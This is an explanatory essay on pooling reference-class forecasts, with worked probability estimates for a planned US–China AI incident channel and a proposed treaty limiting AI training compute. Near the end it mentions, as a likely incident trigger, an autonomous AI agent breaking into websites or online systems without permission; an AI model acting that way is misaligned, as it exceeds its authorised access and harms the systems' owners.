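The linear pool is right if the agreement belongs to exactly one of the classes and the forecaster doesn't know which. Each class's weight is then the probability that the agreement belongs to it. Suppose the incident channel is equally likely to belong to a class in which 95 per cent of arrangements last five years or to one in which 25 per cent do. Its chance of lasting five years is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 60 per cent. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) derives the same formula for statistical models, weighting each model by the probability that it is the best one, given its past performance.

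The logarithmic pool instead fits cases where every class provides some evidence about the same agreement. The handbook prefers it when the experts are known to have used distinct data. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, interpret it as averaging the experts' evidence. Averaging evidence is more cautious than adding it. If the four classes were fully independent and the forecaster started from even odds, she could multiply their odds, which gives about 25 to 1, or 96 per cent. The logarithmic pool gives 69 per cent, which is safer for classes that share members.

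Extremizing is a compromise between averaging and adding, in which forecasters push the pooled figure closer to 0 or 100 per cent. The Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers won a US intelligence forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015, did this with its combined forecasts. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that the practice is controversial and that one expert thought its success in the tournament was a fluke. There is even less reason to extremize rates from overlapping classes.

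The two pools also change differently when new evidence arrives. Suppose the reference classes give 95 and 25 per cent, and then the incident channel opens on schedule. If an on-time opening is three times as likely for a channel that will last as for one that won't, it triples the odds of survival.

- If the forecaster takes the linear pool first and then updates it, 60 per cent becomes 82 per cent.
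- If she updates each class's rate first, she gets 98 and 50 per cent, and their linear pool is 74 per cent.
- The logarithmic pool gives 88 per cent in either order.

Statisticians call a method that passes this test externally Bayesian. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) shows that the logarithmic pool passes it when the weights sum to 1. The linear pool's failure is less serious than it looks, because the 74 per cent comes from leaving the weights at one half. A prompt opening is also evidence that the channel is the lasting kind, so the weight on the 95 per cent class should rise to about 66 per cent. With that weight, the second calculation also gives 82 per cent.

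The logarithmic pool has a problem of its own when there are several ways to fail.

| Outcome after five years | Class A | Class B | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 80% | 40% | 60% | 74% |
| Never opened | 18% | 5% | 11.5% | 12% |
| Opened, then lapsed | 2% | 55% | 28.5% | 14% |

If the forecaster merges the last two rows into "not working" before pooling, the linear pool still gives 60 per cent for "working", but the logarithmic pool falls from 74 to 62 per cent. The logarithmic result therefore depends on how many categories she divides failure into. According to Neyman and Roughgarden, when there are more than two outcomes, the linear pool is the only method that avoids this dependence and also keeps any probability on which all the forecasts agree.

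A forecaster can also choose a pool to match the way they expect to be scored. The linear pool corresponds to the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, and the logarithmic pool to a score based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Forecasts of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent can receive very different logarithmic scores but nearly the same Brier score.

Under its own score, each pool is guaranteed to do at least as well as picking a class at random does on average. With the four illustrative rates, the linear pool's squared error is 0.14 if the agreement survives and 0.39 if it doesn't, while the four separate rates average 0.21 and 0.46. The pool's error is therefore 0.07 lower than the average in either case. The best class may still score better than the pool, but nobody knows in advance which class that is.

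For the running question, the linear pool is usually the better default. Its assumption is easier to state and dispute, it tolerates classes with extreme rates, and it gives the same answer however the forecaster divides failure into types.

### Averaging hazards is not averaging survival

Some researchers report hazard rates instead of survival rates. Averaging hazards that differ and converting the result with the constant-hazard formula gives a lower survival rate over several years than averaging the classes' survival rates. For example, if two equally weighted classes have hazards of 2 and 20 per cent a year, the average hazard is 11 per cent.

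| Years | Survival at 2% | Survival at 20% | Average of the two survival rates | Survival at the average hazard, 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 37% | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 82% | 14% | 48% | 33% |
| 20 | 67% | 2% | 34% | 11% |

Averaging the survival rates and averaging the hazards give nearly the same forecast after one year, but after twenty years the first gives three times the survival rate of the second. Averaging the survival rates is correct if the agreement belongs to one class for life. Fragile agreements end early, so most of those left after a few years are sturdy. The average hazard among the survivors therefore falls from 11 per cent a year at the start to about 7 per cent after five years and 2.5 per cent after twenty, although neither class's hazard has changed. A record with many early endings, such as Nyarko's list of American agreements,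 could thus come from a mixture of sturdy and fragile agreements, even if none became sturdier with age.

Averaging the hazard rates ignores the evidence that survival provides about which rate is right. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) illustrates this with a red button. One theory is that each press has a 50 per cent chance of making a sound, and another is that the button never makes one. Alex gives each theory a weight of one half and never changes the weights. He puts the chance of silence at 75 per cent for each press, and so at 0.75³, or 42 per cent, for three presses. This contradicts his other beliefs, because if there is a 50 per cent chance that the button never makes a sound, three silent presses must be at least 50 per cent likely. If he updated his weights after each silent press, he would put the chance of three silent presses at 56 per cent.

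Averaging the hazards is correct when the same agreement faces both in turn. Suppose US–China relations are calm for half of the next twenty years, with an annual hazard of 2 per cent, and tense for the other half, with an annual hazard of 20 per cent. The agreement's chance of survival is then exp(−10 × 0.02 − 10 × 0.20), or 11 per cent. A forecaster has to decide whether the two hazards apply to different kinds of agreement or different kinds of year. For the incident channel, past suspensions during unrelated disputes suggest that some of the variation is between years.

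### Borrowing strength across classes

Neither pool takes account of how many cases stand behind each rate. A hierarchical model does. It assumes that each class has its own true survival rate, and that these rates vary around an overall mean. The estimate for each class is a compromise between its own record and that mean:

estimate = (successes + k × m) / (cases + k)

Here m is the overall mean rate, and k is the number of imaginary cases at that rate that the model adds to each class. A larger k suits classes whose true rates are probably more similar. Suppose the four illustrative rates come from classes of very different sizes, and m is 62.5 per cent.

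| Record | Raw rate | Estimate with k = 2 | Estimate with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 of 40 | 95% | 93% | 89% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 78% | 74% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 52% | 56% |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 38% | 52% |

The class of four moves furthest, because one success in four is weak evidence of a low rate. The class of forty barely moves.

A forecaster can estimate k from the data. The four raw rates have a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points. Some of that spread is due to chance because the classes are small. Removing that part leaves about 28 points, which corresponds to a k of about 2. Four classes are too few to estimate k precisely, so she should try several values. The model assumes that she had no reason beforehand to expect one class to do better than another. If she thinks undemanding agreements last longer, she should give demanding and undemanding classes separate means.

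The model also forecasts the rate for an agreement that belongs to none of the four classes. The expected rate is the overall mean of 62.5 per cent, but the true rate could easily be 28 points higher or lower.

Averaging models can be seen as a simple case of this approach. In a question that the statistician Andrew Gelman posted on his blog (Gelman (2013), *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*), a reader called it a hierarchical model "in the simplest of forms" and asked when it could improve on a single larger model. The reader suggested that several small models might do better when data are scarce. Data on agreements between rival powers are scarce, so a large model with a term for every feature of an agreement would probably fit chance details of past agreements.

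### Discounting a whole body of older evidence

Clinical trials face a similar problem. A company testing a drug may have only a few patients on the standard treatment but hundreds of records from earlier trials. The earlier patients are relevant, but they were treated in other hospitals and perhaps with poorer care. The power prior, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen developed around 2000, raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

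posterior ∝ likelihood of new data × (likelihood of old data)ᵃ × initial prior

For counts of successes and failures, this means each old case counts as a fraction a of a case. At a = 0 the old data have no influence, and at a = 1 they count in full. Suppose a forecaster has data on five recent US–China arrangements, three of which survived, and a hundred older agreements between other countries, ninety of which survived. The estimates below also include Laplace's two imaginary cases.

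| Discount factor a | Old cases count as | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 57% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 86% |
| 1 | 100 | 88% |

Most of the change comes as a rises from 0 to 0.1, because even a tenth of the old data outweighs the five recent cases. A forecaster who considers an old record "somewhat relevant" and sets a at 0.5 in effect ignores the recent one.

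The power prior applies one discount to a whole dataset, unlike the similarity weights in the previous section. This suits a forecaster who can't score a hundred agreements separately but has a reason to distrust them all, such as their age. In principle she could estimate the discount *a* from how well the old and new records agree, but five recent cases would be too few to do this well.

### Allowing for the possibility that no class fits

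Every method so far assumes that at least one class is informative. A forecaster can relax this by giving some weight, ε, to a vague component that expresses ignorance:

p = (1 − ε) × pooled rate + ε × 50%

With ε at 20 per cent, the linear pool of 62.5 per cent becomes 60 per cent. The adjustment is larger for more confident forecasts, so a pooled rate of 95 per cent becomes 86 per cent.

It also determines how much the forecaster learns from a surprise. Suppose she started with the 95 per cent and an agreement collapses within five years. This had a 5 per cent chance under the pooled classes and a 50 per cent chance under the vague component, so the weight on the vague component rises from 20 to 71 per cent. She would then rely much less on the historical classes in her next forecast about a similar agreement. Statisticians who borrow data from earlier trials sometimes add a vague component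 for the same reason.

The 50 per cent is a convention that depends on dividing the outcomes in two. If the forecaster divides them into "working", "lapsed" and "never opened", assigning equal probabilities gives each 33 per cent. Hájek found the same difficulty in the classical account of probability. This is a good reason to keep ε modest.

### Are equal weights hard to beat?

Economists have compared ways of combining forecasts since the 1960s, and simple averages have repeatedly done about as well as averages weighted by past accuracy, or better. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after finding it in forecasts of economic growth for seven countries. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had similarly reported in 1979 that formulas giving every relevant measure the same weight beat expert judges at tasks such as predicting students' grades, and often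 did about as well as formulas with weights fitted to the data.

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose two forecasters have independent errors, with average squared errors of 1 and 1.5. If the better forecaster gets weight w, the average squared error of the combination is

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 1.5

The best weight is 0.6, which gives an error of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4 per cent worse. A weight estimated from a short record might come out at 0.4 or 0.8, and either gives 0.7, which is 17 per cent worse than the best. Equal weights are therefore the better choice when the record is short, because estimating the weight can reduce the error only slightly and is likely to increase it by more.

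This reasoning applies even more strongly to historical classes, since nobody has a long record of how well each class predicts new agreements. Neyman and Roughgarden show that a forecaster can learn weights from repeated forecasts, with an average shortfall against the best fixed weights that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of forecasts. The incident channel offers only one forecast, which won't resolve until 2031. The Good Judgment Project could give more weight to volunteers with good records because those volunteers had answered many questions with known outcomes.

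An equal-weight average still depends on which classes are chosen. Economists who combine growth forecasts usually start with a set of forecasters who are all predicting the same number. A forecaster of agreements chooses the classes herself, and she can give a favourite class more influence by listing several versions of it. If an optimist adds two near-copies of the 95 per cent class, the average rises from 62.5 to 73 per cent without any new evidence. Dawes's formulas also depended on someone choosing relevant measures and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

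A sensible compromise is to group overlapping classes into families, weight the families equally, and divide each family's weight among its classes. Weighting families unequally then needs a specific justification, such as one family measuring a different outcome.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the classes share. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, notes that a linear pool of overconfident forecasters with similar views may remain overconfident. For example, if every list omits the channels that never opened, the average will be too high for a channel that has only been promised. The review also mentions trimming, which drops some forecasts before averaging. Dropping the highest and lowest of the four illustrative rates gives 65 per cent. Trimming protects against a carelessly estimated outlier, but with so few classes it could discard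 the only one that resembles the case.

### Combining first, then adjusting

*Model combination and adjustment*, a 2013 post by Luke Muehlhauser that Manheim recognised as having anticipated his argument, proposes three steps: choose several reference classes, weight them by relevance and combine them, then adjust the result using details of the case. In his example, a visitor to San Francisco combines online reviews, a friend's opinion and her usual liking for Asian food, and chooses a Thai restaurant. Then someone gives her a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of her sources allowed for this, so she is right to change her forecast of how much she will enjoy dinner.

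The example is a good guide to which adjustments are legitimate, because the fruit has a known effect that the earlier evidence clearly left out. By contrast, a forecaster who lowers the incident channel's chances because US–China relations are tense may be counting the tension twice, since many of the agreements in her reference classes were also between hostile governments.

Muehlhauser also recommended saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that somebody chose the class. A reader's comment on his post gave a reason to prefer "combination" to "averaging". In Bayesian model averaging, the standard method, the weights express uncertainty about which single model is correct. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight moves to one model, even if the truth lies between two models. According to the reader, Monteith and colleagues got better results in a 2011 paper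 by weighting combinations of models instead. For agreements, this means allowing that the channel may behave partly like a hotline and partly like a summit dialogue.

Some evidence for the general approach comes from the Good Judgment Project. In Kokotajlo's account, an hour of training improved volunteers' accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent. Volunteers labelled their explanations with the training principles they had used, and only the use of comparison classes was significantly linked to higher accuracy. He warns that questions with a good comparison class may simply be easier. He also reports anecdotally that the best forecasters often combined several classes. Most of the questions resolved within a year, however. The project's leader, Philip Tetlock, had found in earlier research that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead, which is the length of the forecast for the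 incident channel.

### Five classes for a US–China training agreement

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long the United States and China would take to agree on rules for training dangerous AI models. The agreement he imagined closely resembles the hypothetical treaty on frontier training, but he did not forecast how long it would last. He assumed that both countries' leaders and publics had become seriously alarmed about AI.

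| Reference class | Weight | Average time to agreement (years) |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties on strategic nuclear weapons | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

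The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest shortened it to about four, mainly because he expected frightened governments to hurry, and gave a 90 per cent interval of two to eight years.

His weights hardly affect the result, since equal weights give 4.6 years. Leaving out the inspection agreements has a much larger effect, lowering the weighted average to 3.3 years. That class was also measured differently, from when a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to when its inspection agreement took effect. The two other nuclear classes were measured from the start of formal negotiations to signature, and the two multilateral classes from the first written proposal to signature. The inspection agreements may therefore have the longest average partly because some countries were in no hurry to begin negotiating.

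Guest also acknowledged that some agreements belong to more than one class. Treating the classes as independent therefore makes the range of likely times look too narrow, so he widened his own interval by judgement. He looked for a record of how often proposed agreements are concluded and found none, so his estimate of about 40 per cent for the chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously is an inside view. He multiplied a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what to seek by a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would follow.

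### Reference classes as limits

Davidson used classes differently in his 2021 report, which asked when researchers might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person. He needed a figure for the chance of success in the first year of trying, and consulted four classes:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build suggested a chance above 1 in 3,000, with estimates of 1 in 300 and 1 in 50.
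- High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 suggested a chance below 1 in 100, since the world could not expect several such breakthroughs every decade.
- Technologies that had transformed work and society suggested a chance below 1 in 130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures suggested about 1 in 170. This class had the best data, but he thought it the least relevant.

Davidson wrote that he "did not find it useful to use a precise formula" to combine his reference classes, and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a best guess of about 1 in 300. Treating some classes as bounds lets a forecaster use a class even when it is clearly unlike the case. If she is sure that one kind of agreement is easier to keep than a limit on AI training, its survival rate is a ceiling for the training treaty's. Averaging that rate with the others would pull the forecast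 up towards a figure she already knows is too high.

Davidson did use explicit weights at a later stage. He measured progress towards AGI in three ways: by years of research, by the number of researchers and by the computing power they used. The central estimates for the chance of AGI by 2036 were 4, 8 and 15 per cent respectively. He gave each 30 per cent of the weight, with the other 10 per cent on AGI being impossible, and got about 8 per cent. He revised the weights to reflect that nobody had built AGI by 2020, as the button example requires, but this made little difference here. Other reasonable inputs gave anything from 1 to 18 per cent. The 8 per cent was only a starting point because Davidson deliberately ignored evidence about what AI systems could do.

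A critic quoted in *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a discussion on LessWrong, objected that a "first trial" with its own probability makes no sense for AGI and called the method useless. The reply was that Davidson had tested the assumption and found that it made little difference, and that the first-year probability and the classes behind it mattered most. This defends the mathematics, but it implies that the forecast depends mostly on judgements about which classes are relevant.

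Davidson also concluded that when classes give very different rates, a forecaster should put less weight on her starting estimate and let new evidence move it further. In his model, fifty failures lower a starting chance of 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 if she gives it little weight, but only to 1 in 105 if she gives it a lot of weight. By the same logic, disagreement between classes about the incident channel is a reason to revise the forecast substantially once it is clear whether the line has opened.

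### When the mean describes no plausible world

Suppose a channel between rivals either becomes routine, with a 95 per cent chance of surviving five years, or becomes a bargaining chip, with a 25 per cent chance. With equal weights, the linear pool is 60 per cent. That is the right number for someone placing a single bet on one channel, even though no channel in either case has a 60 per cent chance of surviving.

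The 60 per cent average is misleading when used as a typical rate. Suppose that Washington and Beijing set up ten such channels, and that either all of them are routine or all of them are bargaining chips. The chance that at least nine survive is 46 per cent. If the ten were independent, each with a 60 per cent chance of surviving, it would be 5 per cent. Both calculations give an average of six survivors, but six is unlikely whether the channels are routine or bargaining chips. A government deciding whether to build a backup line needs to know about the two cases more than about their average.

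In *making decisions using multiple worldviews*, another LessWrong discussion, one commenter raised a related objection, arguing that it is a mistake to treat a worldview as a black box that makes predictions about everything. Most worldviews have strong implications for only a few questions, so often only one applies strongly to a given question and there is no need to average. Reference classes are similar, since the hotlines and the Geneva talks bear on different stages of the incident channel's life.

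When classes describe successive steps, such as signing a treaty and then keeping it, the forecaster should multiply their rates.

Other classes rest on competing explanations of why agreements last. If cost determines how long they last, a cheap channel should survive a quarrel. If the general state of relations does, the channel will probably fail along with the rest of the relationship. Averaging the rates from such classes is defensible, provided that the forecaster publishes the components and says what would change the weights. For example, the weight on the cost explanation should rise if officials kept answering test messages during a trade dispute, and fall if they stopped. A forecaster who had kept only the 60 per cent average would not know how far to adjust it.

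## A worked forecast for two AI agreements

The outcome to forecast for the incident channel is compliance: whether it will be working on 25 September 2031. It can't work unless it opens, so the forecast has two factors:

P(working) = P(opens) × P(working, given that it opens)

The rates below come from the historical records. The weights and adjustments are the author's judgements, made in early December 2026, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

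### Five classes for the incident channel

| Class | Estimates | Record | Rate used | Main flaw | Author's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis lines and forums that Washington agreed to set up with Moscow or Beijing | Opening | 7 of 8 opened | 80% | Lists omit promises that everyone forgot | two-thirds |
| G7 and G20 summit pledges | Opening | Yearly scores for many pledges | 60% | Mostly friendly governments | one-third |
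| The same crisis lines and forums, once open | Working | 6 of 7 at five years | 78% | Most anniversaries fell in calm years | 40% |
| US–China maritime talks since January 2020 | Working | Active in 63 of 83 months | 76% | One forum and one long suspension | 40% |
| US–China talks on technology | Working | 0 of 2 at five years | 25% | Two cases | 20% |

The 80, 78 and 25 per cent figures come from small counts, so they include the imaginary success and failure that Laplace's rule adds. The one line that never opened is the joint US–Russian centre for missile warnings, agreed in 2000. The two technology talks are the Geneva meeting on AI and the ministerial cyber talks that followed the 2015 hacking pledge. The 60 per cent figure is roughly the midpoint of the possible range for the share of G7 and G20 pledges that governments kept in full.

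Past crisis lines get twice the weight of summit pledges because they resemble the channel in both the kind of promise and the kind of rivals making it, while the pledges resemble it only in legal form.

For a line that has opened, the older crisis lines are the best match in purpose, and the maritime talks are the best match in parties and period. They get equal weight. The technology talks are closest in subject, but they were meetings, with no line for anyone to answer. The linear pools are:

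- Opening: ⅔ × 0.80 + ⅓ × 0.60 = 0.733
- Working once open: 0.4 × 0.778 + 0.4 × 0.759 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.665

Multiplying the factors gives 49 per cent. The 90 per cent rate for the formal survival of American executive agreements is only an upper limit on the second factor.

### Adjusting for the facts of the case

Nobody has publicly defined an incident or said who will staff the channel. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, which is weaker than September's promise to establish a channel. Because of this, the author takes five percentage points off the chance that the channel opens. A larger cut would be hard to justify while the presidents keep meeting and AI accidents keep giving them a reason to act.

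The November chip controls are a serious irritant. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. Beijing threatened countermeasures the day after Washington announced the rule, but Chinese and American officers began their maritime talks in Shanghai the following day. Senior commanders had also resumed contact in September after a two-year freeze, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The maritime record already reflects past quarrels, so the forecast includes no further deduction for this one.

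The channel's dependence on two leaders does justify a deduction. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump's term ends 32 months before the question resolves. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that reduce the need for presidents to settle every dispute. The channel has no such institution yet, and the Geneva talks ended with a change of president. But older hotlines outlasted many presidents, so the deduction from the chance of the channel working once open is only five points.

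The adjusted chances of opening and of working are 68 and 61 per cent, and their product is 42 per cent. A pessimist might choose 55 and 50 per cent, and an optimist 80 and 75, which gives a range of about 28 to 60 per cent for the product.

### A proposed treaty on AI training

The most detailed proposal for limiting AI training comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to stop the race to build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. By the draft's estimates, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum,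 so the limit would have blocked models that companies had already released in 2025.

The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. The draft has these provisions on duration and exit:

- The agreement has no end date, and the council calls a review conference every three years.
- A member may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, after giving 12 months' notice.
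- During those 12 months it must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable.
- After leaving, it remains open to "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues say the exit terms go beyond those they could readily find in earlier treaties. They also admit that barriers to exit are hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The terms would be even harder to enforce against the United States or China, so the author does not lengthen the forecast because of them.

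By contrast, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a limit on training compute end after five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave on four months' notice. Finke based this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

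Under Finke's version, an agreement that ran exactly as planned would expire on its fifth anniversary and score "no" on formal survival. A forecaster should therefore check whether it is still in force a day earlier.

The length of the notice period makes little difference to an agreement's chance of surviving five years. Suppose governments give notice at 4.6 per cent a year, the hazard for US–Russian weapons agreements since 2000. With 12 months' notice, only notices given in the first four years take effect within the five, so the chance of survival is exp(−4 × 0.046), or 83 per cent. With four months' notice, it is 81 per cent. Longer notice mainly gives the remaining members more time to react.

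### The same steps for the treaty

The treaty question is whether, five years after the draft by Scher and colleagues took effect, the United States and China would both still belong and be keeping to the training limit. This assumes a treaty that may never exist. The author puts the chance of one taking effect by September 2031 at about 4 per cent:

- a 25 per cent chance that both governments become seriously alarmed about AI;
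- a 40 per cent chance that they then negotiate seriously, which is Oliver Guest's estimate;
- a 40 per cent chance that a treaty takes effect in time, since his classes suggest about four years to reach agreement.

The table compares the weights for a line that has opened with those for a treaty in force.

| Class | Rate | Channel weight | Treaty weight | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
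| Crisis lines and forums | 78% | 40% | 0 | They limit nobody's technology |
| US–China maritime talks | 76% | 40% | 10% | Inspections also need routine contact, which a quarrel can stop |
| US–China talks on technology | 25% | 20% | 0 | They imposed no limits |
| Limits on new or dual-use technologies | 63% | 0 | 40% | They are the closest match in what members must do |
| Costly US–China promises | 25% | 0 | 30% | They involve the same parties and a real sacrifice |
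| Environmental regimes | 50% | 0 | 20% | They require costly restraint for a shared benefit |

The 63 per cent comes from the 11 of 17 technology restrictions that count as successes at five years, with Laplace's correction. The costly promises are the 2015 hacking pledge and the Phase One trade deal, both of which count as failures. The environmental rate is the share of 37 rated cases in which a regime changed behaviour. This strictly measures effectiveness, but members can keep a demanding limit only by changing their behaviour, so the author accepts it as a substitute. The linear pool is 50 per cent.

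Under the draft, inspectors or devices would monitor declared data centres continuously. Few of the 17 restrictions had such monitoring, so the author adds five points. The benefit would be larger if the council did not have to approve every surprise inspection by consensus. While the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection of its own sites.

The temptation to cheat would also grow with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. The paper argues that computing power would keep growing even if everyone obeyed the pause, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier in less time each year.

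Suppose a country could secretly divert a fixed share of its chips, and its computing power doubled every year. A secret run that would take 16 months at the start would take four months after two years and one month after four years. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans research on better chips but lets factories go on making existing ones, which would slow this growth without stopping it. The author subtracts ten percentage points, which gives a forecast of 45 per cent. The range is 25 to 63 per cent, which are the rates for the two reference classes with the most weight.

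Once in operation, the channel therefore has a 61 per cent chance of working after five years, and the treaty has a 45 per cent chance. Counted from today, the chances are 42 per cent for the channel and less than 4 per cent for the treaty. The treaty does worse once in force because its forecast gives less weight to communication lines, which demand little of governments, and more to promises that demand a lot. It does worse from today mainly because rival governments seldom sign such treaties.

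### Testing both forecasts

The tests keep the same adjustments throughout. A blank means that the forecast doesn't use that class.

| Change | Channel, once open | Channel, from today | Treaty, once in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 42% | 45% |
| Drop the record of lines that opened | 61% | 34% | |
| Drop summit pledges | 61% | 46% | |
| Drop crisis lines once open | 54% | 37% | |
| Drop maritime talks | 55% | 38% | 43% |
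| Drop technology talks | 72% | 49% | |
| Drop limits on new or dual-use technologies | | | 37% |
| Drop costly US–China promises | | | 56% |
| Drop environmental regimes | | | 45% |
| Use only cases since 2000 | 50% | 28% | 33% |
| Use the logarithmic pool | 63% | 43% | 45% |
| Forecast formal survival instead | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Forecast effectiveness instead | 15% | 10% | 36% |

Both forecasts depend most on which outcome is being forecast. The channel's estimated chance of surviving on paper is 90 per cent, but its chance of making a difference is only 10 per cent. The two effectiveness figures are the least reliable in the table because no reference class supplies a rate for them. For the channel, the author assumes a 50 per cent chance that a serious incident involves both countries while the line is working, and a 30 per cent chance that a message then changes what a government does.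 For the treaty, he assumes that in 80 per cent of the outcomes where both countries comply, there would be less training than without the treaty.

Using only cases since 2000 has the next-largest effect, lowering the channel's forecast by 14 points and the treaty's by 12. It also leaves very little evidence, because only three of the crisis lines and forums and none of the 17 technology restrictions date from this period. The treaty forecast then rests on the maritime talks and two broken promises.

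Switching the pooling rule changes no figure by more than two points, partly because no class in either forecast happens to have a rate near zero or 100 per cent. But removing the two promises that required a real sacrifice raises the treaty's forecast by 11 points, so a forecaster with limited time should spend it finding more US–China agreements of this kind.

### Updating on early signs

News about the channel will probably arrive slowly, and most likely there will be none. Suppose that 70 per cent of such lines that ever open do so within a year. If the channel has still not opened by 25 September 2027, its chance of ever opening falls from 68 to 39 per cent, and the forecast falls from 42 to 24 per cent. An announcement that the channel had opened would raise the forecast to 61 per cent.

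A missed meeting should lower the forecast only moderately, because the maritime talks have recovered from missed meetings before. China missed or suspended them in about three of the seven years since 2020, but the two sides now meet twice a year, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

The author therefore gives a channel that will be working in 2031 a 40 per cent chance of missing a scheduled meeting next year, and a channel that won't be working a 60 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how well it predicted the event, the forecast after a missed meeting is

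P(working | missed) = (0.42 × 0.4) / (0.42 × 0.4 + 0.58 × 0.6) = 0.168 / 0.516 = 0.33

An unanswered call is stronger evidence, but it would also show that the line had opened, so the forecast would start from 61 per cent instead of 42. If such a failure is three times as likely on a line that will be dead by 2031 as on one that will still be working, the odds fall from 1.6 to 0.53, or 35 per cent. The circumstances matter too. The US–China presidential hotline failed after the 1999 embassy bombing but was probably working four years later. Silence during a routine test in a calm month would be a worse sign, because no dispute would explain it.

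The most informative event would be a real incident. Paul Triolo suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online systems without permission. If the two sides used the channel to sort out such a case, the forecast would rise from 61 to 76 per cent, assuming that such a success is twice as likely on a line that will last as on one that will not. If evidence later showed that a message sent through the channel had changed either government's response, the effectiveness question would resolve as "yes" immediately, even if the line closed the following year.
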